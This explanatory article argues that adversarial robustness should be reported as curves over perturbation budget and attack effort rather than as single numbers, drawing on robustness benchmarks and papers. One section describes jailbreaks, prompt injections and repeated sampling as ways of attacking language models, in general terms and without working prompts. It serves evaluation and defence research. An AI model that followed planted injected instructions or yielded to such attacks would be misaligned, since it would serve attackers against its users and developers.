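# Reporting model robustness as curves over attack budget and attack compute

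## What a single robustness number holds fixed

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model. For an image classifier, they usually report the share of images it still labels correctly under attack. For a language model, they usually report the share of attacks that get it to produce something its developer tried to prevent. Either figure is a point estimate that describes the outcome at one attack strength, which the evaluator picked. The alternative is to attack at many strengths and plot the outcomes as a curve. Security researchers recommended this more than a decade ago, but the best-known leaderboard for image classifiers still ranks models by single numbers.

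### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model err. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on them to computer security in 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave the message readable. The subject drew wide attention from 2014, after experiments showed that barely visible changes to a photograph could make object-recognition neural networks mislabel it.

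"Barely see" is too vague to test, so researchers use a norm, which measures the size of a set of changes as a single number. A classifier receives an image as a long list of colour values, and the attacker's perturbation is a list of the same length, with one change per value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every value, but none by more than a set amount. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and ℓ0 counts how many values changed.

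The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. Colour values run from 0 to 255, but software commonly rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

Robust accuracy then has an exact definition. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a benchmark presented in 2021, define it as the share of inputs on which the classifier predicts the correct class for all permitted perturbations:

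robust accuracy at ε = share of test pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y its true label, f the classifier and δ the perturbation. A single successful δ in the permitted region removes an image from the count. At ε = 0 the attacker cannot change the image, so the figure equals ordinary accuracy, known as clean accuracy.

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the attack succeeds, and it need not add up to 100% with robust accuracy. For untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calculates ASR only over images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. If clean accuracy is 80% and the attack flips a quarter of the correctly labelled images, ASR is 25% and robust accuracy is 0.80 × (1 − 0.25) = 60%, as long as the attack does not accidentally correct any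 images the classifier had wrong. For targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, the paper divides by all the images instead.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can try every δ. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy for these norms is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so in practice no known method does it efficiently for large models. Evaluators search instead, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD).

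PGD needs white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its parameters. The evaluator starts from a random point inside the budget, computes the gradient to find the direction that raises the model's error fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step lands outside the budget, the evaluator moves it back to the nearest point inside. The cycle repeats, and each round is one iteration. Evaluators often restart the search from several random points because a search can get stuck.

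A search that finds a wrong label proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists for a given input. Croce and colleagues leave these lower bounds out of their benchmark because they often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for models not trained for certification.

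A case that Biggio and Roli recount shows how loose the upper bound can be. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they conjectured that the detector was robust because it was nonlinear. They were wrong; their attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. Biggio, Roli and others then wrote a gradient-based attack for nonlinear classifiers, which Šrndić and Laskov later used to show that detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

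Failures like this led to standard bundles of attacks. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different measure of the model's error. Another searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, and the last, the Square Attack, uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the final robustness number is the share of images that survive all four.

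AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for almost every model that Croce and colleagues tested. But AutoAttack can also end its search too early. One model had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and this fell to 7.40% when the benchmark's team reran the Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one. The model and the attack budget were the same, so about three-fifths of the apparent robustness came from ending the search early.

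Adversarial training has held up better against such attacks than any other defence. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were the most robust of the 16 they compared. Developers must also choose an ε for training, and RobustBench tests models under the same threat that they were trained against.

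### Threat and effort

Any robust accuracy figure depends on two kinds of setting, threat and attack effort. The norm, ε, and the attacker's access to the model define the threat, or what the attacker may do. Access ranges from white-box to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Iterations, restarts, queries to the model, and computing time describe attack effort, or how much the attacker does within that threat. The phrase "attack strength" can mislead in older papers because it has been used for both. Biggio and Roli use it for the size of the perturbation, and Dong and colleagues use it for the number of iterations or queries.

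The two kinds of setting affect the number differently. Raising ε changes what the number measures, so a model's accuracies at 4/255 and 8/255 are separate results, and neither corrects the other. Past some size, the measurement stops being meaningful because the attacker can destroy the content of the image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 makes most images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, unrecognisable. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

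More iterations at a fixed ε bring the upper bound on robustness down towards the true value without changing the quantity being estimated. As *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out, extra queries can reveal that a defence is weaker than it looked, but never that it is stronger.

Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should not limit iterations to save compute, because few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. They recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack does not succeed more often. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on standard image datasets usually converge within 1,000 iterations, though in some cases evaluators have needed a million.

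Unlike Carlini and colleagues, Dong and colleagues count a defence that collapses after 100 iterations as more resistant than one that collapses after 10, even though the true robust accuracy of both is zero. For white-box attacks, the view of Carlini and colleagues seems more convincing, since ninety more gradient steps take an attacker very little extra compute. The view of Dong and colleagues is stronger when the attacker must send queries to a remote service. Black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries, and the operator of the service can detect that many, charge for them or block them. The number of queries is then partly a limit on the attacker and partly a measure of how thorough the evaluator was, so a report has to state it.

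### Language models and repeated attempts

Most attacks on language models change text rather than pixels, and text has no agreed norm, so these attacks have no counterpart to ε. The two main types are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Evaluators attack the model on each goal in a list and report ASR as the share of goals achieved.

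A robustness number also depends on how evaluators decide whether an attack succeeded. For an image classifier, the true label determines this. A language model may comply in full, comply in part, or comply with useless information, so evaluators need a person, or more often another model, to judge each response. Two judges with different standards can produce different ASRs from identical responses.

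The larger difference is that an ordinary image classifier is deterministic, so it always gives the same image the same label, while a language model in normal use draws each piece of text at random from a set of probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Croce and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem and excluded image classifiers with built-in randomness from RobustBench, partly because the decision may differ between runs on the same input and "even the definition of robust accuracy differs" from that of a deterministic network.

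For a sampled language model, then, the number of attempts is a real attacker resource. With a classifier, more effort brings the estimate closer to the true robust accuracy at that ε, which is the quantity of interest. Repeated sampling has no such useful limit. If a prompt has any fixed, nonzero chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as tries accumulate, so the limit gives almost no information about the model. ASRs after one attempt and after a hundred can both be correct, because they describe attackers who make different numbers of attempts. A developer can affect that number by blocking accounts or limiting the rate of requests.

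Some kinds of effort work against language models as they do against classifiers. For example, an attacker who uses more computation to search for one effective prompt gets closer to the worst-case prompt. Evaluations often mix this kind of search with plain repetition, and a single attack success rate cannot separate their effects.

### The advice to plot curves, and the practice

The recommendation to vary the budget is about as old as public interest in adversarial examples. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), which first appeared in a journal in April 2014, describes a designer choosing between eight spam filters, which combined two kinds of linear classifier with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated attacker could change up to a set number of words in each spam email, by inserting words typical of legitimate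 mail or disguising words typical of spam.

With no attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so a conventional test would have given the designer no reason to prefer any of them. As the number of changed words rose, their performance fell at very different rates, and one filter, logistic regression with the largest vocabulary, stayed clearly ahead. By 50 changed words, every filter's performance had dropped to zero, so a single test at that budget would not have distinguished them either.

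Biggio and Roli later called such plots security evaluation curves. The curves appeal to security engineers because they support statements of the form "if the input changes by at most ε, performance should drop by at most δ." Such a statement is only as reliable as the attack used to produce the curve, for the same reason that the PDF detector failed. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing "point-wise" measures with robustness curves, which track performance against ε.

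Carlini and colleagues had given the same advice earlier that year, adding that a curve of accuracy against budget also lets evaluators check their own evaluation. With a large enough budget, every attack must succeed on every image, so if accuracy never reaches zero, the evaluator has applied the attack incorrectly. They list the lack of such a curve among the flaws that can invalidate a robustness claim.

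Few papers followed the advice. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020). Twelve reported results at a single perturbation budget, and five used a few arbitrarily chosen budgets. Only five examined a wide range. Three of those studied randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input to compute a certified distance for that input, so producing a curve takes little extra work. The sample is small and from one period, but it covers work by specialists at the venues where standards ought to be highest.

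RobustBench then built the single budget into a public ranking. Its ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and its ℓ2 budget is 0.5 on both CIFAR datasets. Croce and colleagues describe these values as thresholds from the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every image inside the budget. Risse and colleagues, however, write that, to their knowledge, nobody has given reasons for the customary values. Even if Croce and colleagues are right, their account justifies only an upper limit on ε, not skipping the smaller budgets that an attacker may also use.

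A leaderboard needs a rule for ranking models, and a common ε at least means that every entry is tested against the same threat. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues described benchmarks that still evaluate at one arbitrary ε, despite long-standing guidelines to report the complete curve. They found that moving ε away from the reference value changes the rank of nearly every defence they tested.

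## Accuracy at every perturbation size

Model rankings change with the attack budget ε because models lose accuracy at different rates as ε grows. A robustness curve shows the whole decline by plotting robust accuracy against ε.

The curve is easiest to understand one image at a time. For each test image there is a smallest perturbation that makes the model mislabel it. The size of that perturbation, under a chosen norm, is the image's minimal adversarial distance, d(x). Scionis and colleagues define the curve as the share of images whose distance exceeds ε:

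ρ(ε) = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test images)

An image that the model gets wrong without any attack has a distance of 0, so it never counts as robust, and ρ(0) is clean accuracy. An image with a distance of exactly ε doesn't count at ε either, because an attacker with that budget can reach the wrong label. Each image stops counting at its own distance and stays out at larger budgets, so the curve is a staircase that only goes down. On a test set of 10,000 images, each image changes accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the staircase looks smooth.

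Two numbers that papers often report are points on this curve. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the curve's height at that budget, and the median adversarial distance is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists the mixed use of these two measures among the reasons why results from different attack papers are hard to compare. Because both measures come from the same curve, they must be consistent. Dong and colleagues, for instance, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with an iterative gradient attack and found a median distance of 0.030 and a robust accuracy of 48.3% at 8/255, which is 0.031. Half the images were misclassified at a budget of 0.030, so slightly under half were still classified correctly at 0.031.

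Göpfert and Göpfert plot robust error instead of robust accuracy, so their curves rise with the budget and a better model has a lower curve. They also define a margin curve, which shows how often a perturbation within ε can change the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has a perfect margin curve, since nothing changes its answer, but on a test set with ten equally common classes its robust error is 90% at every budget.

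### Ten images and two models

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same ten images and finds these minimal distances, in units of 1/255:

- Model A: 0, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11
- Model B: 0, 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves.

| Budget (in 1/255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% |
| 6 | 90% | 60% |
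| 8 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 30% | 50% |
| 12 | 0% | 40% |
| 16 | 0% | 20% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who tests only at 6/255 reports that model A is far more accurate than model B, 90% to 60%. At 8/255 the models tie, and at 12/255 B leads 40% to 0%. Each result is correct, but a reader could not infer the other two from it.

The tie is probably the most misleading of the three, because 8/255 is the customary budget for CIFAR-10 and a leaderboard would list the models as equals. At the next larger budget, A loses half of its remaining accuracy and B loses a sixth. A withstands small perturbations on nearly every image and then fails on all of them within a narrow range of budgets, while B fails on a few images at small budgets and stays correct on others at much larger ones. The better choice depends on how large a perturbation the attacker can make.

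### Two ways to compute the curve

PGD in its usual form works within a fixed budget, so each image yields only a success or a failure. To draw a curve with such an attack, the evaluator reruns it at each budget on a grid.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a binary search on each image takes fewer attacks than a full grid. An evaluator who wants each image's distance to the nearest 1/255, on a range up to 32/255, needs 32 attacks per image with a full grid and five with a binary search. The search tries 16/255 first, then 8/255 if the attack succeeds or 24/255 if it fails, and keeps halving the range. Dong and colleagues built their curves this way for fixed-budget attacks.

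The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, because a perturbation of size 5 also fits inside a budget of 9. Real attacks sometimes fail at the larger budget, because changing the budget changes the path the attack takes, and it can miss an adversarial example that it found at a smaller budget. Carlini and colleagues treat any fall in the success rate as the budget grows as a sign that the attack is flawed. An evaluator can at least repair the curve by keeping the smallest successful perturbation ever found for each image.

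Minimum-norm attacks skip the grid. They search for the smallest change that makes the model err, and they return one distance per image. Scionis and colleagues describe how they turned a version of PGD into an attack of this kind:

1. The attack uses the gradient to estimate how far away the nearest wrong label lies, and sets its first radius accordingly.
2. It takes PGD steps inside that radius.
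3. Whenever the perturbed image fools the model, the attack records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far and shrinks the radius towards that size. Whenever the image doesn't fool the model, the attack expands the radius.
4. The adjustments get smaller as the run goes on, and the attack finally returns the smallest successful perturbation.

The evaluator then sorts the distances. Once ε passes the k-th smallest of the n distances, accuracy is (n − k)/n, which is how the table above came from the two lists. One run gives the accuracy at every ε, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose budgets in advance.

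An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, so both constructions produce a curve that lies on or above the true one. The gap can differ between models, so when two measured curves are close, a stronger attack may lower one more than the other and remove a crossing or create a new one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running several attacks and keeping the most successful attack's result for each image.

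The compute required used to be a fair objection to curves. Risse and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even approximate curves took a great deal of compute for the best classifiers on large datasets. By 2026, Scionis and colleagues could draw curves for 30 defences under four norms on a single graphics processor, using 1,000 images per model. That takes more compute than running one attack at one budget, but it is within reach of a research group that can train the models.

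### Checking the attack at the far end

As a sanity check, Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the axis until accuracy reaches zero. Under ℓ∞, with colour values between 0 and 1, the axis never needs to go past a budget of 1. That budget permits every possible image, so accuracy there must be zero unless the model gives the same answer to everything.

The check is already useful at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every picture grey. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained networks on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and found that training seemed to succeed even at budgets of 0.5 and above. They noted that this should be impossible, so the attack used during training must have been failing to find perturbations that existed. A test at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 would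 not have revealed this failure.

Other norms have similar ceilings. Carlini and colleagues note that on MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. A paper that reports a median adversarial distance above 9 therefore contains a mistake.

### A proof that rankings can always reverse

Risse and colleagues proved that testing at a handful of budgets does not guarantee that the same classifier will be more robust at other budgets. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second.

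Their construction uses only a number line. Each classifier has a cut-off and assigns everything below it to class 0 and everything above it to class 1. The classifier Left has its cut-off at −8, and Right has its cut-off at +8. All the class 0 data lies below −8 and all the class 1 data lies above +8, so both classifiers label everything correctly when there is no attack.

A class 0 point at −11 is 3 away from Left's cut-off but 19 away from Right's, so for any budget up to 8 it can lower only Left's accuracy. Points on the right-hand side can lower only Right's. Whoever designs the data can therefore shape each curve independently and make the curves cross as often as they like. For example, seven equally likely points are enough to make Left more accurate at budgets 2 and 6 and Right more accurate at 4 and 8: two at −11, two at −15, one at 9 and two at 13.

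| Budget | Left, share still correct | Right, share still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 4 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 6 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 8 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

An evaluator who happened to test at 2 and 6 would conclude, from two budgets that agree, that Left is the more robust classifier.

The ten-image example shows that two models can swap places between measured budgets, but its data are made up, so it doesn't show how often real models do. A grid can still rule out a swap in some intervals, because accuracy never rises as the budget grows. If A's accuracy at the upper of two neighbouring budgets is higher than B's accuracy at the lower one, then A leads everywhere in between. In the example, A still has 90% at 6/255 and B starts with 80% at 0, so A leads over the whole range from 0 to 6/255. The grid doesn't establish a lead for A between 6/255 and 12/255, so the evaluator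 has to measure accuracy there.

### Reversals between real models

Risse and colleagues then looked for crossings in practice. They compared five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. One was trained ordinarily, and the other four were trained for robustness with different methods: standard adversarial training; the KW loss function, from a certified defence; a method that pushes the model's decision boundaries away from the training images, combined with adversarial training; and a variant of that method for several norms at once. The robust accuracies under ℓ∞, converted from their published error rates, were as follows.

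| ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | KW | Margin method plus adversarial training | Margin method for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training is the best at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, while KW goes from third to first over the same range. All three budgets lie within the range that CIFAR-10 papers commonly use, so reporting any row of this table in a paper would have seemed normal.

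Adversarial training ranks last by a single percentage point, and a stronger attack might change that, but it is much less likely to erase the 19-point deficit to KW at 8/255. A bigger reservation is that these networks are weak. The best CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested keep about 68% accuracy at 8/255, and a curve that starts to collapse at 2/255 may not be much of a guide to them.

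Dong and colleagues compared two stronger models, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on attacked and unattacked images. The TRADES model was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Both models had been trained for a smaller budget of 8/255, or about 0.03.

The broadest evidence comes from Scionis and colleagues, who in 2026 used AutoAttack at ten budgets to rank 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking somewhere in that range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

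Those numbers are strong evidence against single-budget leaderboards, but two things weaken it a little. Twelve of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained for ℓ∞ and only four for ℓ2 alone, so the ℓ2 ranking mixes specialists with models that weren't designed for ℓ2. The RobustBench leaderboard avoids this by testing models under the threat they were trained for. Rankings also exaggerate small differences. At the reference budget of 4/255, three of the ImageNet models score 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each figure is about 1.6 points. Using the same images for every model makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a change in order among those three would still mean very little.

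The strongest counter-evidence comes from the same study. Scionis and colleagues looked for pairs of models whose order flips at a budget larger than the reference value, and under ℓ∞ they found only one. In that pair, the ImageNet model that leads by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 falls behind at larger budgets. Most of the rank changes among the ten ImageNet models must then come from budgets below 4/255, where clean accuracy still matters a lot, or from near-ties. Under ℓ2, they show a CIFAR-10 pair whose order also flips, with a 12-point lead at the reference budget of 0.5 that disappears at larger budgets.

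For ℓ∞, the ranking of models at the reference budget seems to predict their ranking at larger budgets fairly well, but their ranking at smaller budgets less well. This is a reason to report accuracy at smaller budgets, at least. A few papers already do. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and notes that many papers use only one value, typically 8/255.

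### What happens just past the training budget

Model A's accuracy in the ten-image example stays at 90% up to a certain budget and then falls to zero within five steps. Real models can show a similar drop, often at the ε their developers trained for.

Risse and colleagues found a change of slope in the curves for networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both networks had a training budget ε of 0.1, and both curves bend at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that the bend "could be a sign of overfitting" to the training budget. Training penalises the model for every image closer than ε to the decision boundary, but doesn't reward it for moving the boundary further away. A training procedure can therefore score well by moving the boundary to just beyond ε for as many images as possible. This shows up in the curve but not in a test at the training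 budget alone.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, call the sharp drop in accuracy a "robustness cliff". Shaeiri and colleagues found that an MNIST model trained at a budget of 0.3 kept 91% accuracy at that budget but only 15% at 0.4. When they took a model trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more rounds at 0.4, it reached 94% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4. A test at 0.3 alone would have shown a gap of three points between these two models, compared with 75 points at 0.4.

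On CIFAR-10 they tried the same thing with larger targets, starting from a model trained at 8/255.

| Training budget | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Each of the three models is the most accurate at some budget. The models whose accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows have lower clean accuracy, and the one with the flattest curve misclassifies two-thirds of unperturbed images. Shaeiri and colleagues attacked only with PGD, using 200 steps, so all the accuracies under attack may be somewhat too high.

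*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports the same pattern in Fashion-MNIST models trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The model trained at 0.2 stayed robust at attack budgets where the other had weakened. The paper concludes that robustness does not carry over from one budget to another.

A model's accuracy may fall sharply when attacks exceed the size it was trained on. Shaeiri and colleagues say that nobody should expect a model to resist such attacks. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should be judged by the threat it claims to withstand, so an attack outside the stated limits doesn't refute the claim. Both points are fair to the developer, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at 8/255. Someone choosing a model to use may therefore be better off with one whose accuracy declines gradually, even if it scores a few points lower at the training budget.

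Wong and colleagues propose adjusting the attack budget ε for each training image instead of using one fixed value. They start with a small ε and repeatedly multiply it by a constant factor until the attack succeeds or ε reaches a maximum, so images that are harder to attack get larger perturbations. The model can then become robust beyond a single threshold without learning from perturbations that no classifier could resist.

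### Where the axis should end

Extending the curve to zero accuracy helps check the attack, but it is a bad way to compare models. Robust accuracy always compares the model's answer with the original label, so once a perturbation changes what the picture shows, the wrong answer is counted as correct.

Measuring how far apart the classes are is one way to find the budget at which perfect robust accuracy becomes impossible. If a cat picture and a dog picture are distance D apart, an attacker with a budget of at least D/2 can turn either one into the same picture halfway between them, and no classifier can label that picture correctly for both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in four datasets, after setting aside a few duplicated or very noisy images.

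| Dataset | Customary ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 (23/255) |

Yang and colleagues also proved that when the classes are this far apart, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to half the distance. They conclude that the clean accuracy lost in current robust training must be due to the training methods and isn't inherent in these datasets. Risse and colleagues made similar measurements but placed the unavoidable conflict at the full distance, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. By the halfway argument, it begins at half that. Risse and colleagues also found larger smallest distances than Yang and colleagues did, probably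 because they used fewer images, and the closest pair is usually farther apart in a smaller collection.

Distances between existing pictures give only a loose upper limit on the budget, though, because an attacker isn't restricted to pictures in the dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether small changes alter what people see. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they searched for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then changed the original towards that image as far as the budget allowed and asked people to label the result. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

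At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the altered digits had a new label, and at 0.4, 37% did. When the researchers altered the digits by hand, the figures were 26% and 88%. So at 0.4, slightly above the halfway point of 0.37, a careful person can turn most handwritten digits into different ones.

They then tested a certified model, whose developers had proved that it would keep the original label on 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the hand-made examples, the model agreed with the human labellers 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even when a change altered which digit a person would see. The same doubt applies to the 90% that Shaeiri and colleagues achieved at 0.4 on MNIST, because a model that scores that well is probably ignoring changes that would matter to a person.

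MNIST is an extreme case because its images are so simple. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually assume that perturbations of up to 8/255 leave the true label unchanged. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this by showing people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images at 8/255 no longer fit their original label and that human accuracy on such images levels off near 90%. The study was small and used images made against a robust model, and there is evidence that these fool people more easily than images made against an ordinary model. Even so, it suggests that perfect accuracy at 8/255, the most common budget in the field, would indicate a problem.

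Even someone who labelled every altered picture correctly would therefore have a falling robustness curve. On CIFAR-10 that curve would start near 100%, drop to roughly 90% at 8/255, and keep falling. Where a model's curve lies above it, the difference isn't extra robustness.

To serve both purposes of the axis, evaluators should extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero to check the attack, mark the budget at which people start to change their labels, and compare models only to the left of the mark. In the ten-image example, if labels hold only up to 8/255, B's lead at 12/255 is irrelevant, and A is at least as good as B at every budget that matters. If labels hold up to 16/255, B's lead counts and neither model is clearly better. By the same reasoning, the reversal that Dong and colleagues found at 0.15 on CIFAR-10 looks less important, because perfect robustness on that dataset is already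 impossible from 0.106.

Any single cut-off on perturbation size is a compromise for the whole dataset, so a report should give the reason for choosing it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the smallest perturbation that changes the true label differs from image to image, and they prove that building a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

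### Why the norm must be stated

A budget of 0.5 means very different things under different norms. Budgets in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 can each allow perturbations that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by that much, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. This is more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single colour value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

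Göpfert and Göpfert proved that a model's accuracy curve under ℓ∞ can never lie above its curves under ℓ2 or ℓ1. A perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, which is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, so the ℓ∞ attacker has the most freedom at the same numerical ε. They infer that robustness under ℓ∞ is enough to show robustness under any of these norms. That is true but of little practical use for images, because it requires the same ε under both norms. Proving robustness at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 this way would require robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is impossible.

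In practice, models specialise. These are AutoAttack results from Scionis and colleagues for three of their CIFAR-10 defences, at the usual budget for each norm.

| Norm used in training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ (8/255) | Accuracy under ℓ2 (0.5) | Accuracy under ℓ1 (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |

Each model is more accurate than the others under the norm it was trained against. The ℓ∞ model's 9.1% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks is the most worrying result, because RobustBench has no ℓ1 ranking and leaderboard readers would not see it.

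Changing the norm can also change the shape of a nonlinear classifier's curve, and all modern image models are nonlinear. Göpfert and Göpfert constructed data in which every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a curved decision boundary. The model's accuracy on this data drops from perfect to zero at a single budget under ℓ2, but declines in steps under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For a linear classifier, Göpfert and Göpfert showed that switching norms only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally by a constant factor. That factor depends on the classifier's weights, so the curves of two linear classifiers can stretch by different amounts. Risse and colleagues give an example in which two such curves cross under ℓ2 but never meet under ℓ∞.

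## Accuracy as the attack gets more iterations and queries

A robustness curve varies ε, the limit on how far the attacker may alter the input, and keeps the attack's effort the same. Dong and colleagues recommend also plotting accuracy at a fixed ε against the number of iterations or, for attacks that can only query the model (black-box attacks), the number of queries. On CIFAR-10 they fixed ε at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and allowed black-box attacks up to 20,000 queries.

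At a given ε, more attack effort can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest point of a white-box effort curve is the best estimate. The rest of the curve helps the evaluator judge whether the attack had converged.

Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can change with the number of attack iterations as well as with ε. In a white-box test, such a change usually means that the shorter attack had too few iterations for one of the models. When the attacker's queries are limited, the change matters in itself, because the better defence depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

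An evaluator can draw an effort curve from a single run by recording the step at which PGD first changes each image's predicted label, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* calls steps-to-failure. The share of images that survive more than t steps is the accuracy after t steps, just as the share whose minimal adversarial distance exceeds ε is the accuracy at ε. The paper tested small Fashion-MNIST networks with 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images per model. Two adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and gradient behaviour during the attack, but their steps-to-failure clearly differed.

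The number of steps an attack needs depends on how the evaluator sets it up, unlike the minimal distance. Carlini and colleagues note that this number is generally proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. At a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 can reach the edge of the permitted region in four iterations, while steps of 0.1/255 need 80. A smaller step stretches the curve to the right, so two models' curves are comparable only if the attack used the same settings on both.

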